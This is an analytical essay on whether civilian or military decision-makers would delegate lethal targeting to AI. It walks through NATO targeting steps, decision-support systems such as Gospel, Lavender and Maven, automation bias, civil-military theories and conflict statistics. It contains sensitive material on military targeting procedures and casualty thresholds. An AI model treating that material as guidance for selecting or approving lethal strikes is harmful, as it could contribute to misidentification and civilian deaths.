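# Civilian and Military Decision-Makers and the Delegation of Lethal Targeting to AI

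## What is being delegated, and by whom

Armed forces began using computer programs to sort information and suggest courses of action in the 1970s. For decades, some missiles have also selected targets within limits that people set before launch. Artificial intelligence (AI) has expanded both uses. Programs that learn from large sets of examples now recognise vehicles in drone footage, translate intercepted speech and rank people or buildings for attack. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran in 2026. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), they used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons for an attack. Armed forces have also used AI in operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

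In most democracies, people who are not serving officers hold final authority over the armed forces, which political scientists call civilian control. Elsewhere, officers govern, or civilians govern and let officers run defence largely as they like. It is an open question whether this difference affects how much lethal targeting a country hands to software. The question is hard to answer because "civilian", "decision" and "delegation" can each mean several things.

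### Starting a war and choosing what to strike

A president, a cabinet or a parliament usually decides whether to begin or join an armed conflict, which is called the resort to force. Targeting means choosing, checking, approving and striking particular people or objects once the conflict is under way. It falls mostly to officers, who may do it thousands of times in one war.

Separate bodies of law govern the decision to use force and the conduct of the fighting. The first is *jus ad bellum*. Under the UN Charter, states must refrain from the threat or use of force against one another's territory or independence, except in self-defence or after a decision by the Security Council. The second, international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, binds the aggressor and the victim alike. *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, a short guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives two reasons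 for keeping them separate. Each side in a war claims to be the victim of aggression, so if humanitarian law applied only once the aggressor had been identified, that dispute would prevent it from protecting anyone. The people it protects also need it whichever side they belong to.

A leader may be slow to enter wars but careless about targets once in one, or the reverse. Evidence about who starts wars therefore doesn't directly show who delegates targeting to machines. The decision to use force and the choice of target do sometimes overlap. When President Trump ordered the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020, lawyers argued about both whether the United States could use force there and whether it could target him. The overlap would be greater if an autonomous patrol boat opened fire during a peacetime standoff, because targeting software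 would have started a use of force that only a government should decide on.

### One air strike, step by step

Suppose a NATO force is fighting another state's army, which directs its drone attacks from the upper floors of an office block in a town. Clerks and visitors fill the lower floors by day. The procedure for this hypothetical strike follows NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, with some details from its American counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018).

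Politicians act before any officer opens a file on a particular building. The North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member governments, approves broad sets of targets, such as enemy headquarters. It also approves the level of civilian harm the force may accept and the rules of engagement, which state when, against whom and with what limits the force may attack. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who commands NATO's operations, delegates this authority to the commander of the task force in the field and may keep some of it.

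Intelligence analysts and the air, land and naval commands under the task force commander then nominate particular targets. An analyst might notice unusual radio traffic and staff cars around the office block over several weeks, and propose the building for a list of candidate targets. Software already does much of this work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Israel's Gospel system uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to find buildings and infrastructure to attack. A companion system, Lavender, gives individual people a risk score based on data such as phone records and frequent changes of address. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the Maven Smart System, the main American platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before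 large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. Far fewer targets are struck than the system can process.

Someone must next confirm that the building is what the analyst thinks it is. NATO requires positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, which covers both its location and its function. Intelligence staff at least one level above the task force check the file. A validation board, which the commander chairs or delegates to a staff branch, then tests it against the commander's aims, the law and the credibility of the sources. Image recognition can help with location and can match antennas or vehicles to known types, but function is harder to establish. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that staff often find it difficult to discern what a target does and must infer it from known facts. Antennas on the roof of an office block may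 mean that it houses a headquarters or a relay station, or that a headquarters was there until last month. Software can assign a probability to each possibility, but an officer who accepts that probability also accepts the inference behind it.

Specialists then estimate what the attack would do to civilians. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts consider how close other buildings are and model different weapons and times of attack. *Targeting*, a set of slides on the process (Van Hoofstat, 2018), includes a sample sheet for a headquarters with an instruction to attack only at night. The sheet gives the figures 250 and 12, apparently the expected casualties by day and by night, and we can use them for the invented office block. Analysts already rely on computer models and tables of population density for such estimates, so software could take over nearly all of this step.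 In NATO's doctrine, the estimate aids the commander's judgement and does not replace it.

The estimate also determines who decides. For example, if the task force commander may approve attacks with up to 20 expected civilian casualties, the commander can approve the night attack alone, but a daytime attack would have to go to a higher authority, perhaps as far as the council. National rules work similarly. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* counts a target as "sensitive" if the expected civilian harm exceeds a national threshold or if attacking it might cause political trouble. A program that wrongly estimated 15 casualties for the daytime attack would mislead the commander and keep the file from reaching a politician.

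A legal adviser should have been involved in preparing the target file from the start. The adviser checks that the building is a military objective (the principle of distinction) and that the expected civilian losses are not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage (proportionality). The planners must also have taken all feasible precautions, such as attacking at night. The commander remains responsible. A program could retrieve the relevant rules or check the building against the list of protected sites. But the law does not specify how many civilian casualties a given military advantage can justify, so a program cannot look up whether twelve are too many for one headquarters. Software that answered that question would apply a weighting of casualties against military advantage that someone had chosen earlier or that no one had consciously chosen.

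Whoever holds what NATO calls target engagement authority approves strikes. The commander puts a target, such as an office block, on a prioritised list, which amounts to an order to attack, and may let subordinates approve lesser strikes. A government can also refuse, through its national representative, to let its aircraft take part. Programs can rank the list and match aircraft to targets, and no technical barrier stops a force from letting a program approve the list as well. American commanders promise not to allow that. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, they distinguish AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to hitting it) from AI that controls it.

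The aircrew make the last decision. Over the town, they must still call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the building is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive, for instance because a crowd has gathered outside. Software can replace people at this stage too. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that guides a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile has an algorithm that captures fixed targets without the operator. Its makers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would fill less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. A missile that homes on a shape also won't turn away from a crowd unless its designers gave it a way to do so.

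### How much the person still decides

AI systems used for targeting are of two kinds. A decision-support system, such as Gospel, Lavender or Maven, recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can attack without the operator's input. Usage elsewhere varies, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The distinction matters because a rule for one kind of system may not cover the other. After the Iran war, in which planners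 relied on decision-support systems, Congress wanted governance for those as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

A second vocabulary describes where the person stands. With a human *in* the loop, a person must start each attack: the commander approves the office block and the pilot releases the bomb. With a human *on* the loop, a person can only watch and stop the attack. The force might send a drone to circle over the town and strike any vehicle that matches an enemy command truck, while an operator follows the video with a finger on the abort key. Jam the video link, and the operator drops *out* of the loop if the drone carries on. (The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Department of Defense, without insisting on any one of these positions.)

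These terms describe who has the formal power to start or stop an attack, but not whether that person has the means to use it. Deliberate targeting, the kind in the walk-through, allows days or weeks. If the headquarters in that example moved by truck every few hours, the staff would have to switch to dynamic targeting and complete the same steps within the day, or within minutes. In a scenario published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the picture behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty of those seconds. Reporters have described shorter intervals in practice, about twenty seconds per recommendation from Lavender, though the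 Israeli army rejects the reporting as baseless and calls the system a database that aids human analysts.

In ninety seconds, a commander can read that an office block is a headquarters, that twelve casualties are likely and that an adviser sees no obstacle, but nobody could check in that time whether any of it is true. A large number of targets also leaves too little time for checking. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day would take about 830 hours, or more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts. At twenty seconds per target, four people could get through them.

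A commander who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one has delegated the choice of target to the machine, even if the procedure gives the commander final authority. If a system makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong, a commander who approves 95 per cent of them, good and bad alike, will on average order 95 strikes, of which 9.5 are mistakes. That is the same error rate as if nobody had reviewed them. A commander who approves 95 per cent of the good recommendations but only 20 per cent of the bad ones will on average order 87.5 strikes, of which two are mistakes. Both commanders are in the loop and refuse some strikes, so both look vigilant on paper. Short deadlines make this kind of delegation more likely, and so does automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong.

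Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes this as a reason to stop relying on last-second approval. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat has something to do with a white van. Any decision about a particular van, whether by a person or a program, trades the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing a family. Santoro wants commanders and designers to fix that trade-off in advance through doctrine, rules of engagement and system settings. People in the field would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, instead of second-guessing single strikes. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a tired human under pressure is unlikely to do better with a truly novel case.

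Santoro's argument is strong when the operator knows nothing that the system does not, and he limits it to that case. It is weaker when the person involved has a separate source of information. A legal adviser who has just heard by radio that families are sheltering in the office block can catch an error that nobody anticipated when choosing the settings, while a monitor who looks for patterns across many strikes would notice only after several had gone wrong. Santoro is surely right, though, that whoever sets the balance between the two errors holds much of the real authority. In an AI-assisted force, that may be an engineer or a ministry official who is far from the commander at 02:47.

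### Who counts as a civilian

"Civilian" and "military" can refer to who rules the state, to who heads the defence institution, or to whether an individual has served. A country's leadership is often civilian in one of these senses and military in another. James Mattis had spent more than forty years in the Marine Corps when he became American secretary of defense in 2017. He was a civilian official in a civilian government, but Congress had to waive a law that then barred officers from the post for seven years after they left active duty. In Pakistan in the mid-2000s, General Pervez Musharraf was both president and chief of the army, while his defence minister, Rao Sikandar Iqbal, was a civilian politician.

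Some governments cannot be classified cleanly as civilian or military. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi left the Egyptian army in 2014 to run for president, and Egypt's constitution reserves the defence ministry for an officer. If military government means rule by serving or recently serving officers, Egypt plainly met the definition that year, but it is unclear how long after retirement an officer still counts as recently serving. Classifying individual decision-makers by military service is just as difficult, because the category includes both a conscript who spent two years in an army kitchen and a general with four decades of command. In countries with conscription, it also includes most male politicians.

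A difference found in one of these senses can't be assumed in the others, because each would affect decisions differently. The type of regime affects whether a leader has to fear or please voters, a party or fellow officers. The head of the defence ministry shapes budgets, rules and which proposals go up for approval. Personal military service may shape what someone believes about force, soldiers and perhaps machines. A finding that American veterans think differently from other Americans would therefore tell us little about how a junta behaves.

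### From politicians to commanders, from people to machines

Delegation in the office-block strike happened in two stages. The council let commanders approve attacks on headquarters up to a certain level of harm without asking each time. The commanders, or the staffs below them, then let software do things that people used to do, such as finding the building or estimating the casualties. Political leaders can delegate a lot at one stage and little at the other. A prime minister who insists on approving every strike may be choosing from a list that a program drew up, and so has still given up much of the choice. Another may leave everything to generals who distrust the software and have analysts check each building by hand. American presidents have moved the authority to approve strikes up and down the chain of command more than once, and none of those changes by itself delegated any task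 to a machine.

Willingness to delegate could even be high at one stage and low at the other. A politician who suspects that officers will bend the rules might prefer software that applies a casualty limit the same way every time. Officers who are glad to receive authority from politicians might resent passing it on to a program that they cannot question. The need for speed, however, encourages delegation at both stages. A system that finds a moving target in seconds is of little use if approval from the capital takes six hours, so a government that buys such systems will face pressure to let commanders decide, and commanders will face pressure to let the system decide.

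No published study appears to have tested directly whether civilian or military control changes how much targeting a state delegates to machines. Secrecy is one obstacle, and Wood and colleagues admit that any discussion of some military systems requires educated guesswork. Another is that few states are known to have used AI targeting in war. The available evidence is indirect, and each kind addresses only part of the question. Theories of civil-military relations predict who should want to delegate, and to whom. Statistics on which governments and leaders start conflicts concern the decision to use force, and surveys of officers, veterans and officials mostly concern personal military service. The history of strike approval shows politicians giving authority to commanders and taking it back. Only experiments on AI advice, and the policies and conduct of the states that have these systems,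 bear directly on delegation from people to machines.

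## What theories of civil-military relations predict

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about what officers and politicians want from each other and how each side gets its way. Little of that work mentions targeting software, but the motives it describes would shape decisions about such software. Each theory has implications for decisions to start a conflict, restrict what the armed forces may strike, and hand steps in targeting to a machine. Most of the implications for machines are inferences that the theorists did not make.

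### Two pictures of the professional officer

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) treats officers as members of a profession with its own expertise and code. In his model, politicians make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy. Officers obey any legitimate government and stay out of politics, and in return politicians let them run military affairs. Huntington called this bargain objective civilian control and thought it would keep the armed forces obedient and effective. It is the dominant model in the United States, according to FPRI's *What Military Officers Need to Know about Civil-Military Relations* (2013), though politicians have often broken the bargain.

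Huntington describes officers as pessimists who expect threats, ask for large forces and advise against using them unless success is likely, so his theory predicts cautious advice before a war. Once a war begins, it predicts few political limits on targeting, because choosing targets looks like the military work that politicians agreed to leave to officers. Larson (1974), in *Military professionalism and civil control*, described Huntington's ideal profession as one that seeks victory efficiently and disregards nonmilitary considerations. Such officers could still follow the law of armed conflict, but they would resist a minister who wanted to spare a building because bombing it would embarrass an ally.

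The theory's predictions are less clear for machines. The decision to replace an analyst with a program seems technical and therefore one for officers, but politicians could fairly claim it as policy if the program weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage, because that weighing involves a political judgement. It is also unclear what officers would choose. They should adopt a program that finds enemy headquarters faster if their profession prizes effectiveness, but they have reason to refuse one that makes expert judgements about violence for them if they see those judgements as what defines the profession.

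The sociologist Morris Janowitz wanted officers to share more of the values of the society around them. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960, new edition 1971), he separated "absolutists", who see total victory as the goal of war, from "pragmatists", who treat force as one tool of foreign policy alongside economic and ideological ones. He proposed that armed forces become a "constabulary force", which is "committed to the minimum use of force" and seeks workable international relations instead of victory (quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre). He later conceded that the book had expressed the idea vaguely.

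Constabulary officers would be wary of escalation and would accept tight limits on targets. They would judge machines by evidence about harm, so they would welcome a program that let them destroy a truck with a smaller bomb but distrust one that produced more targets than their staff could check. Huntington believed that liberal values imported from civilian life would weaken the armed forces, so his officers should discount public unease about machines that kill. Janowitz's constabulary officers should share that unease, or at least take it seriously.

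### What armed forces want for themselves

Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera explain military behaviour by the needs of large organisations. Organisations try to reduce uncertainty, and an attacking army faces less of it than one that waits, because it can follow its own plan and force the enemy to react. An offensive strategy also helps to justify larger budgets and more freedom from politicians. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen applied organisation theory to France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He compared it with balance of power theory, which predicts that states will respond to the strength of their rivals and that politicians will take a closer interest in military plans as danger grows.

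Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, pointed out that European armies planned to attack in 1914 even though trenches and accurate fire had given defenders a huge advantage in the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. He concluded that the plans reflected the needs of military organisations more than the weapons of the day. If armed forces still work this way, a targeting program's accuracy will only partly determine whether they adopt it.

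*Militarism* (Van Evera, 2001) describes armed forces as "both unwarlike and war-causing". It argues that they do not want war, but exaggerate foreign threats and the ease of conquest to win money and independence, and that politicians who believe them may then start a war. Before 1914, for example, the German navy's press office planted thousands of newspaper articles, and professors toured the country to argue for a bigger fleet.

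Van Evera also disputes Huntington's claim that officers are more cautious than civilians. By his rough count, neither side is consistently keener on war. Israeli officers pressed reluctant civilians to fight in 1956 and 1967, but German generals were more cautious than Hitler, and Italy's chief of staff advised Mussolini against war in 1940. Van Evera finds this balance only after excluding imperial Germany, imperial Japan and several other states whose officers pushed for war, because he thinks those officers had come to believe their own propaganda. Excluding them is fair when testing whether officers have an inborn taste for war, but they are still relevant to whether military influence makes war more likely, whatever the officers' reasons. Van Evera admits that neither he nor Huntington surveyed all the evidence.

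The organisational accounts predict that officers will resist political limits on targeting, which reduce their independence. The same accounts suggest that officers could either favour or resist delegating targeting to machines. Software that finds targets faster helps an attacker keep the initiative and may justify new spending, but Van Evera expects armed forces to resist inventions that threaten careers. As late as May 1940, the British Air Staff tried to shut down production of the Spitfire and the Hurricane, the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain.

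Much of the military's resistance to AI would depend on whose job it takes. A program that gives an air force's pilots more targets should meet less resistance than an aircraft that flies without them. Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, reasons similarly about AI in *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published by War on the Rocks. She imagines the commander of a carrier group telling a system simply to protect the carrier, bypassing the officers who now coordinate its defence. She expects parts of the armed forces to fight such changes, as General Matthew Ridgway fought President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear retaliation in the 1950s.

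### Orders, monitoring and punishment

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) compares politicians and officers to an employer and an employee. The politician (the "principal") wants a task done, and the officer (the "agent") knows more about how to do it but may prefer to do something else. Officers are "working" when they do what politicians want and "shirking" when they don't, so even a general who energetically bombs the wrong kind of target is shirking. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas apply to African democracies, compares the politician to a car owner who must ask a mechanic which repairs are necessary. The mechanic earns more from expensive repairs, and officers who dislike a mission can likewise overstate its cost.

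Feaver assumes that officers value honour and autonomy, and want policies that give them overwhelming superiority in battle and do not risk their lives needlessly. Whether they shirk depends on whether they expect politicians to notice and punish them. Feaver stresses that punishment is not automatic. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War, but President Clinton left Colin Powell in post after Powell helped to block Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) used these two cases to work out when presidents punish officers.

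The expected penalty for shirking is the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment after detection, times the severity of the punishment. Suppose an officer would gain 10 by ignoring a limit on targets and lose 100 if dismissed. If politicians detect half of such violations and punish half of those they detect, the expected penalty is 25, and the officer obeys. If they punish only one in ten of those they detect, the expected penalty falls to 5, and the officer does better by ignoring the limit. Even if politicians then detected every violation, the expected penalty would rise only to 10, which equals the gain.

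In Feaver's theory, politicians decide whether to go to war, and officers influence them through estimates of threat and cost. Officers may have strong reasons to favour force but act cautiously because civilians can punish them if it fails. The statistical study *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* tests this explanation and favours it. A general who has seized power and no longer answers to civilians might therefore lose that caution.

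Feaver's theory predicts that politicians will restrict targeting when they care how the armed forces fight and can readily monitor them, and that officers will evade limits that put their own troops at risk. Officers have reason to like AI targeting systems because these can keep people out of danger and add to superiority in battle, but also reason to dislike them because software may let politicians interfere from a distance. Feaver gives politicians the last word even when officers know better: "civilians have the right to be wrong." A commander who secretly uses a program the government has banned is therefore shirking, even if the program would have saved lives.

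### Politicians who interfere

Eliot Cohen rejects Huntington's bargain, which his book *Supreme Command* (2002) calls the "normal theory". According to The National Interest's *Fighting Men*, the book studies how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion repeatedly broke it. They learned enough about the details of war to ask officers awkward questions, according to Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command*. They also promoted people who disagreed with them and kept the final decision. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue". He thinks it is better than having commanders merely carry out a strategy set by civilians, as in Vietnam, or having politicians leave strategy largely to commanders, as in the 1991 Gulf War. The Hoover Institution's account of the book gives both examples.

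A minister who followed Cohen's advice would ask how often targeting software mistakes an apartment block for a headquarters, who chose its settings and what it does when the radio link fails, rather than leave the software to the general staff or ban it without examining it. Cohen's advice is not a prediction that an ordinary minister will ask these questions. Asking them may not lead to tighter limits either, since the minister may decide that the existing ones are too strict.

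The dialogue between civilian and military leaders also needs someone who can answer questions about the advice. Risa Brooks recalls the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo made a move so puzzling that its opponent, the Go champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. She suggests that politicians who receive equally puzzling military advice may discount it or consult a program of their own. If the two programs disagreed, a minister would be no better informed unless somebody could explain the disagreement.

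### When the agent is a program

Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* traces the chain of delegation in a democracy back to the public, which gives the government its authority over the armed forces. Monitoring and punishment work differently at the other end of the chain, where officers rely on software.

AI may make it easier for civilians to monitor officers. A program can record every recommendation, the data behind it and the number of seconds an officer took to approve it. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver's theory predicts that monitoring becomes less intrusive as it becomes more burdensome, so these records should lead to more intrusive monitoring. If inspectors drew 50 of 5,000 daily recommendations at random and spent half an hour on each, they would need 25 hours, about a day's work for three people. If a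 tenth of the recommendations were wrong, the sample would contain five errors on average. To find them, inspectors would still need independent evidence of what each target was, which the program's records may not supply.

Officers would probably not accept closer scrutiny passively. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argued in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that commanders who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain more with the president over the resources committed to a crisis. Software could also monitor soldiers. Emelia Probasco and Minji Jang suggest in their essay in CSET's *Military AI* (2025) that it could become a coach or even an enforcer of ethics on the battlefield.

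The opacity of AI works against all this. Risa Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers and politicians know, because it will be harder to explain why a program produced a given output. Politicians may then suspect officers of using the technology as cover to get the policy they already wanted. Suppose a commander who wants more strikes lowers the confidence score at which a program recommends a target from 0.9 to 0.7. The extra recommendations would appear to come from the program alone, and the minister would never see the settings file that records the commander's decision. Van Evera argues that armed forces already shape debates about defence by choosing what to classify, and they could classify the settings file too.

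Delegation to AI changes punishment most, because the threat of dismissal cannot deter an image-recognition program. The punishment term in the calculation above is zero, so better monitoring has no deterrent effect on the program. Inspectors can find faults for engineers to repair, but the prospect of inspection won't make the program more careful. Deterrence has to work on the commander who approved the strike, the official who certified the system, and the firm that built it, each of whom can blame another. Politicians may also be reluctant to punish an officer who relied on an approved system, which leaves that officer with less reason to check its advice.

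An advantage of using a program is that, unlike the officers in Feaver's theory, it has no career to protect and so no motive to exaggerate a threat to win a larger budget. The company that sells the program might have that motive.

### Rulers who fear their officers

A ruler who distrusts the army may see an advantage in using a program, since punishment has no effect on it. In *Rulers and Generals*, Kedziora and Stone (2009) model a ruler who can't judge battlefield conditions and a general who can if competent. After seeing the result of a battle, the ruler decides whether to keep the general. Democratic leaders can credibly promise a dismissed general a comfortable retirement. Autocrats can't, because no institution holds them to the promise and they may fear that a former commander will return in a coup.

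Fear can keep a general from acting on useful knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that attacking under good conditions is worth 10 to a general but carries a 20 per cent risk of failure and dismissal. If dismissal means a loss of 20, the expected loss is 4, and attacking makes sense. If dismissal means execution, a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 200, so a general whom the ruler trusts will stay put despite knowing that an attack would probably succeed. The ruler will replace a general with a record of defeats who refuses to attack, so that general will attack despite knowing that conditions are bad.

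A targeting program can't join a coup of its own accord or refuse an order out of sympathy with a crowd, so an insecure ruler might give it tasks that a secure one would leave to officers. This argument is speculative, but it follows from what Kedziora and Stone say about autocrats and generals.

But the ruler would then depend on whoever programs and maintains the machines. Those people are agents too, and the ruler may understand their work even less than a general's. There are also fewer of them. If 50 of 500 pilots refuse to fly, the ruler loses a tenth of the force, but if one engineer locks everyone else out of the program that directs a drone fleet, the ruler may lose the whole fleet or have it used against them. Rosa Brooks (not the Risa Brooks quoted above) argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) that new technology has created means of coercion outside the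 armed forces, whereas people who worry about civilian control assume that the armed forces are the main holders of the means of violence.

Even so, engineers are less obvious rivals to a ruler than generals, because they don't command troops or enjoy an army's prestige. A ruler with loyal technicians, perhaps from the ruling family or party, might reasonably prefer them to officers. The argument from distrust therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Rulers who fear the army have reason to favour machines if they trust the people who run them.

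If fear of a coup leads rulers to delegate targeting to machines, they should delegate more where a coup is more likely, whether they are civilians or military officers. A general who took power in a coup has good reason to fear other generals, while an elected prime minister in a stable democracy has almost none.

### A small model of the choice

A simple model, with purely illustrative numbers, brings several of these motives together. Let *g* be what a decision-maker gains per engagement by letting a machine perform a step in targeting. Let *p* be the added chance of a serious error compared with a person doing the same step, and *c* the cost of such an error to the decision-maker. The decision-maker delegates if

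*g* > *p* × *c*.

If delegation brings a gain of 2 and raises the chance of an error by 0.01, it is worthwhile for the decision-maker when their own loss from an error would be below 200. A loss of 150 makes the expected loss 1.5, which is less than the gain, but a loss of 300 makes it 3. The victims' suffering counts only to the extent that the decision-maker cares about it or has to answer for it.

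Suppose a minister and a general each expect a gain of 2 from delegating targeting to AI and a loss of 150 if a strike is mistaken. With a 1% chance of a mistaken strike, the expected loss is 1.5, so both would delegate. Now suppose the minister faces an election in which voters would blame the minister for a mistaken strike on a wedding. If that blame adds 150 to the minister's loss, the expected loss rises to 3, and the minister refuses. The general doesn't face voters but may face a court for approving the strike. If legal liability adds 100 to the general's loss, the expected loss is 2.5, and the general refuses too.

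Concern for their own troops can reverse both decisions. If the machine keeps soldiers away from enemy fire, a general who knows those soldiers might value each engagement at 3 instead of 2, which exceeds 2.5. The minister may have an electoral reason to care about the same soldiers. If voters punish governments for military funerals, the minister's gain might rise to 3.5, above the expected cost of 3. Elections can thus push a politician in either direction, depending on whether voters mind more about foreign civilians or their own soldiers. (If the machine's likely errors include firing on friendly troops, concern for them raises the cost as well as the gain.)

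The blame and liability that ministers and generals face also depend on the country. A minister who can plausibly blame a faulty program risks less than one whom voters hold responsible for buying it. Official certification might protect a general who trusts a system, or a court might ask why the general ignored the system's known faults. The model can't predict whether the minister or the general will face more blame or liability in a particular country.

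The added chance of error is also an estimate, and politicians usually get it from the armed forces. A minister who would lose 300 from an error refuses if officers report an added chance of 0.01, but agrees if they report 0.005, because the expected loss falls from 3 to 1.5. An officer who wants the system can therefore get it without defying the minister, by interpreting the test results optimistically. If the machine makes fewer errors than a person, *p* is negative, and both the minister and the officer delegate whenever there is any gain.

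The model treats each error separately, which is its least realistic feature. Over 5,000 engagements, an added 0.01 chance of error in each means 50 extra errors. A minister might stay in office after one error but be forced out after the tenth, so each error may do more political damage as the number of engagements rises. An officer responsible for only a few of those engagements may never notice the pattern.

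Without competitive elections, neither a military ruler nor a civilian autocrat risks losing office at the polls over casualties. A junta may still fear soldiers' anger over heavy losses, which would give it more reason to use machines. On this reasoning, how much a government delegates depends more on whom it answers to than on whether its leaders are military or civilian.

### What follows for the three choices

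The table gives each theory's predictions. Cohen's entries describe what politicians ought to do.

| Theory | Starting a conflict | Restricting targeting | Handing targeting to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington | Officers advise caution | Officers want a free hand in operations | Effectiveness speaks for it, professional judgement against |
| Janowitz | Constabulary officers avoid escalation | Officers accept tight limits | Depends on harm to civilians and on public opinion |
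| Posen, Snyder and Van Evera | Military influence raises the risk of war | Officers resist limits | Officers favour it if it aids attack and independence, and resist it if it threatens careers |
| Feaver | Politicians decide; officers can distort the estimates | Politicians restrict more when monitoring is cheap; officers evade limits that endanger troops | Officers gain safety and superiority but may lose autonomy |
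| Cohen | No clear prediction | Politicians should probe the limits, which may tighten or loosen them | Politicians should question the system in detail |
| Distrust of the army | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Insecure rulers favour it if they trust the engineers |

The theories' firmest prediction is that officers will want fewer political limits on targeting than politicians do. Huntington, Feaver and the organisational theorists all expect this, and only Janowitz gives a reason to expect otherwise. The theories contradict one another about starting conflicts, so evidence about actual wars could count against some of them.

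Theories of civil-military relations do not settle whether civilian and military decision-makers will choose to delegate lethal targeting to AI. Officers' support for a program depends on whether it gives them more freedom or lets a ministry supervise them, and changing who can see its records could change which of these it does. Politicians' preferences depend on whom voters blame and on whether anyone outside the armed forces can check the error rate.

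Military governments are harder still to predict. Huntington, Feaver and Cohen all describe officers who serve civilians, and Feaver doubted that his theory works where coups are a real danger. A general who takes power keeps his military training and perhaps his concern for the troops, but civilians can no longer punish him, and he begins to fear other generals as a ruler would. These theories don't explain which of these factors would matter most when he decides how far to trust AI with targeting.

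## Cross-national statistics on who starts conflicts

Scholars of civil-military relations disagree about whether officers hold governments back from conflict or push them into it. Political scientists have tried to settle the question by counting how often different governments start conflicts. They mostly count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from a warning by a gunboat to a full invasion. Researchers use disputes because wars are too rare for much statistical work. Mukhametov, in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, lists only 38 wars between states from 1946 to 2007, using a definition that requires sustained combat and at least 1,000 battle deaths.

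Researchers usually treat the state that made the first military move as the initiator. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, notes two weaknesses in this approach. A state that strikes first because it fears an attack looks like the aggressor, and the data include minor incidents that no political leader authorised. If the captain of a patrol boat fires across a disputed line without orders, researchers may count the shot as his government's decision.

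### Military governments and four kinds of dictatorship

Todd Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* (2004) was the first quantitative test of the idea that officers are more cautious than civilians about using force. He found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. The caution of American officers may therefore depend on civilian oversight, as Feaver's theory implies.

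Many states with firm civilian control are democracies, unlike military governments. If democracies start fewer disputes for reasons other than civilian control, a simple comparison will overstate its effect. Several later studies therefore compared military governments with civilian dictatorships.

The political scientists Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006) sorted dictatorships by whether they rest on the army or a ruling party, and by whether one person dominates. An army regime is a "junta" if its leaders rule collectively, as in Brazil after 1964, and a "strongman" regime if one person dominates, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. A party regime is a "machine" if its leaders rule collectively, as in communist Hungary, and a "boss" regime if one civilian rules without effective restraint from colleagues.

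Lai and Slater concluded that military regimes initiated more disputes than party regimes, and that it mattered little whether one person dominated the regime. They argue that a party helps rulers control society and keep the elite together, and that military rulers without one are less secure, so they start conflicts abroad to rally support at home. In *Militarism and Dual-Conflict Capacity*, Wilson and Martinez Machain argue that the same institutional weaknesses make military autocracies less able to fight at home and abroad at once. If so, the juntas with the most reason to start a conflict abroad may also be the least able to fight it.

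Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, puts more weight on who can punish the leader. In a machine, senior civilians can hold the leader to account, and they tend to be sceptical of military force. A junta's leader answers to fellow officers, whose training makes force seem more necessary and effective. Nobody inside a boss or strongman regime can effectively punish the leader for a failed military action. Weeks expects strongmen to start the most disputes, followed closely by bosses, then juntas and finally machines. She doubts Lai and Slater's explanation because crises at home don't occur often enough to account for the general pattern.

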